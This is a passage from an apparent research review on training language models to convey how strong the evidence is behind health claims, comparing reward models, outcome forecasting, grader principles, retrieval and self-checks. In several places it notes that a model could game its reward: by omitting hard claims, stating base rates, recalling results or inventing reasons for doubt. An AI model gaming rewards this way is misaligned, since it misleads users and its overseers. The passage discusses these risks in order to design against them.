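The doctors in Jung and colleagues' study took six minutes per fact. At that rate, ten experts who each graded the same 1,000 claims would need 1,000 hours in total, and judging evidence is probably slower than checking a fact against a review. A developer would therefore train a reward model to imitate the panel, and that reward model could acquire the biases that Fein and colleagues found.

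A correction by Fein and colleagues might help. They recorded a reward model's internal activations for the same answers with and without a hedge, calculated the average difference, and removed that component when the model scored new answers. The corrected models no longer penalised hedging in the same way. They scored plain answers higher on questions they could judge correctly, and hedged answers higher on those they got wrong. The correction removes a bias against hedges, but it can't train a reward model to identify which claims need them.

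If the panel's experts graded only the claims in an answer, a chatbot could also score well by leaving out any claim that was hard to word.

### Claims whose outcome is now known

A developer could give the model the evidence that existed before a decisive study, ask for a probability, and score that probability against the result. Igoe and colleagues did this with their laboratory and genetic data. They trained versions of Qwen3 30B on 32,000 hypotheses from each of three fields and rewarded probabilities close to the outcome. One version, which produced only a number and no text, gave supported hypotheses a higher probability than unsupported ones 82% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. Its Brier score was 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The versions that wrote out a probability were better calibrated, but reasoning first gave them no advantage.

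When Igoe and colleagues trained the number-only version on two fields and tested it on the third, it stayed calibrated but became much worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. It kept 70% of the fully trained version's performance on drug experiments and 26% on genetic studies. It may have stayed calibrated partly because half of the hypotheses in every field were true. A model trained on hypotheses about cancer cells probably wouldn't learn which claims about diet are well supported.

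Outcomes of this kind are easy to collect where a laboratory has run thousands of similar experiments, but for the causes of disease they are rare and can take decades to arrive. Training a model on a list of famous medical reversals would teach it that findings backed by strong evidence are usually overturned. A model could also score well without weighing the evidence, either by stating the average success rate every time or by recalling results from its training data. To prevent recall, the developer would have to use studies published after the model's training data ends.

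A model trained to forecast which claims will hold up might become better at it than the experts. It would still have to tell users what the experts currently know, and keep its own forecast separate.

### Written principles and a grader model

A grader model can score each answer against a list of principles, such as "Give a reason for each doubt" and "Don't present an association as a cause", and the score becomes the reward in training. Published guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic could supply some of the principles. This grading costs little to run, works on any question, and can cover the parts of an answer that have no evidence rating.

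However, the grader may apply the principles poorly. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and vagueness was one of the features on which the models' judgments differed most from people's. A grader biased toward vague answers could reward the empty hedges that its principles forbid.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, discourages them from hedging throughout to score well. It allows one hedge per 90 words and cuts the reward by about 10% for each extra one. This rule suits image captions better than causal explanations. The recommended answer about depression and serotonin is about 160 words and uses "probably" or "may" four times. If the rule counted those words, the answer would lose about a quarter of its reward, even though evidence supports each hedge. A better rule would penalise only hedges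 that would also fit an unrelated question.

A model could also learn to invent reasons for uncertainty. A statement such as "The trials are small and disagree" seems to follow the principles, but a grader without access to the trials can't tell whether it is true. The developer should therefore give the grader the relevant review.

### Asking a reader about the evidence

Combining two of these ideas might work better: training could keep Band and colleagues' simulated reader but ask it a different question. After reading an answer about irritable bowel syndrome, the reader would estimate how strong the evidence is for each claim, and the reward would depend on the probability the reader gave to the panel's grade.

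An overclaim would mislead the reader and lower the model's reward. An empty hedge or the omission of an important claim would leave the reader unsure what to believe. The model might learn that the easiest way to inform the reader is to print "moderate certainty" after every sentence, so the developer would also have to reward readable prose. Real people would need to check the result, because a simulated reader may interpret "probably" differently from a patient. This combination is only a proposal.

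### Cheaper measures

The simplest improvement that needs no new training is to have the model look up a graded review before it answers. Jung and colleagues' systems did worse on health questions when they couldn't open the Cochrane reviews, so access seems to help. A list of evidence and gaps made some of Koneru and colleagues' models more likely to abandon a sound rating when challenged, so a system should retrieve the verdict and the reasons for it, not just the studies. Retrieval can't help when no good review exists or the review is out of date.

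In a second pass, the model rereads its draft and checks each causal claim. Okumura's models recovered most of their caution when a follow-up message asked them to reconsider, but the scenarios were all about business and all had weak evidence. A health version should also include settled claims, since a model asked to look for doubt may find it even there. The check that Kalai and colleagues used, in which a model compares two of its own answers, is less suitable for causes because a model that repeats the same popular misconception in both answers will pass.

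The developer could also use a separate estimator to flag weak claims for a person or another model to check. As a comparison for their own method, Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether another model's answers were right. Its average error in confidence was 0.07 on familiar questions but 0.24 on unfamiliar ones. An estimator of evidence strength would probably also do worse on new topics, and Tayebi Arasteh's did little better than chance on an unfamiliar grading system. Flags are therefore more useful for choosing which claims to check than for changing the wording automatically.

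Retrieval and a second pass are probably the best place to start, because a developer can try both in a few days and remove them if they fail. If they work, the corrected answers could also serve as training examples.

The table separates results from proposals. The health results all come from questions with a reference answer, such as a diagnosis or a reviewer's conclusion.

| Method | What researchers have shown | What is only proposed for health explanations |
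|---|---|---|
| Reward based on a reader's predictions | Better calibration on trivia and biomedical questions | Asking the reader how strong the evidence is |
| Calibration term in the reward | Better calibration on factual questions and mathematics | Applying it to causal claims in free text |
| Confidence that changes with the evidence | Better estimates of whether a clinical diagnosis will be right | Adding or removing studies instead of a patient's test results |
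| Training on known outcomes | Better forecasts of laboratory and genetic results | Training on claims about diet, medicines or causes of disease |
| Evidence grades or expert panels | Usable standards for scoring answers | Using them as rewards |
| Principles with a grader model | Automatic scoring of health answers against written criteria | Rewarding specific reasons for doubt, checked against a review |
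| Retrieval of graded reviews | Higher scores on questions taken from Cochrane reviews | Retrieving the grade and its reasons for questions about causes |
| Second pass over causal claims | More caution in business advice | Checking health answers, including settled claims |
| Outside estimator | Good error prediction on familiar factual questions | Flagging weak causal claims on new topics |
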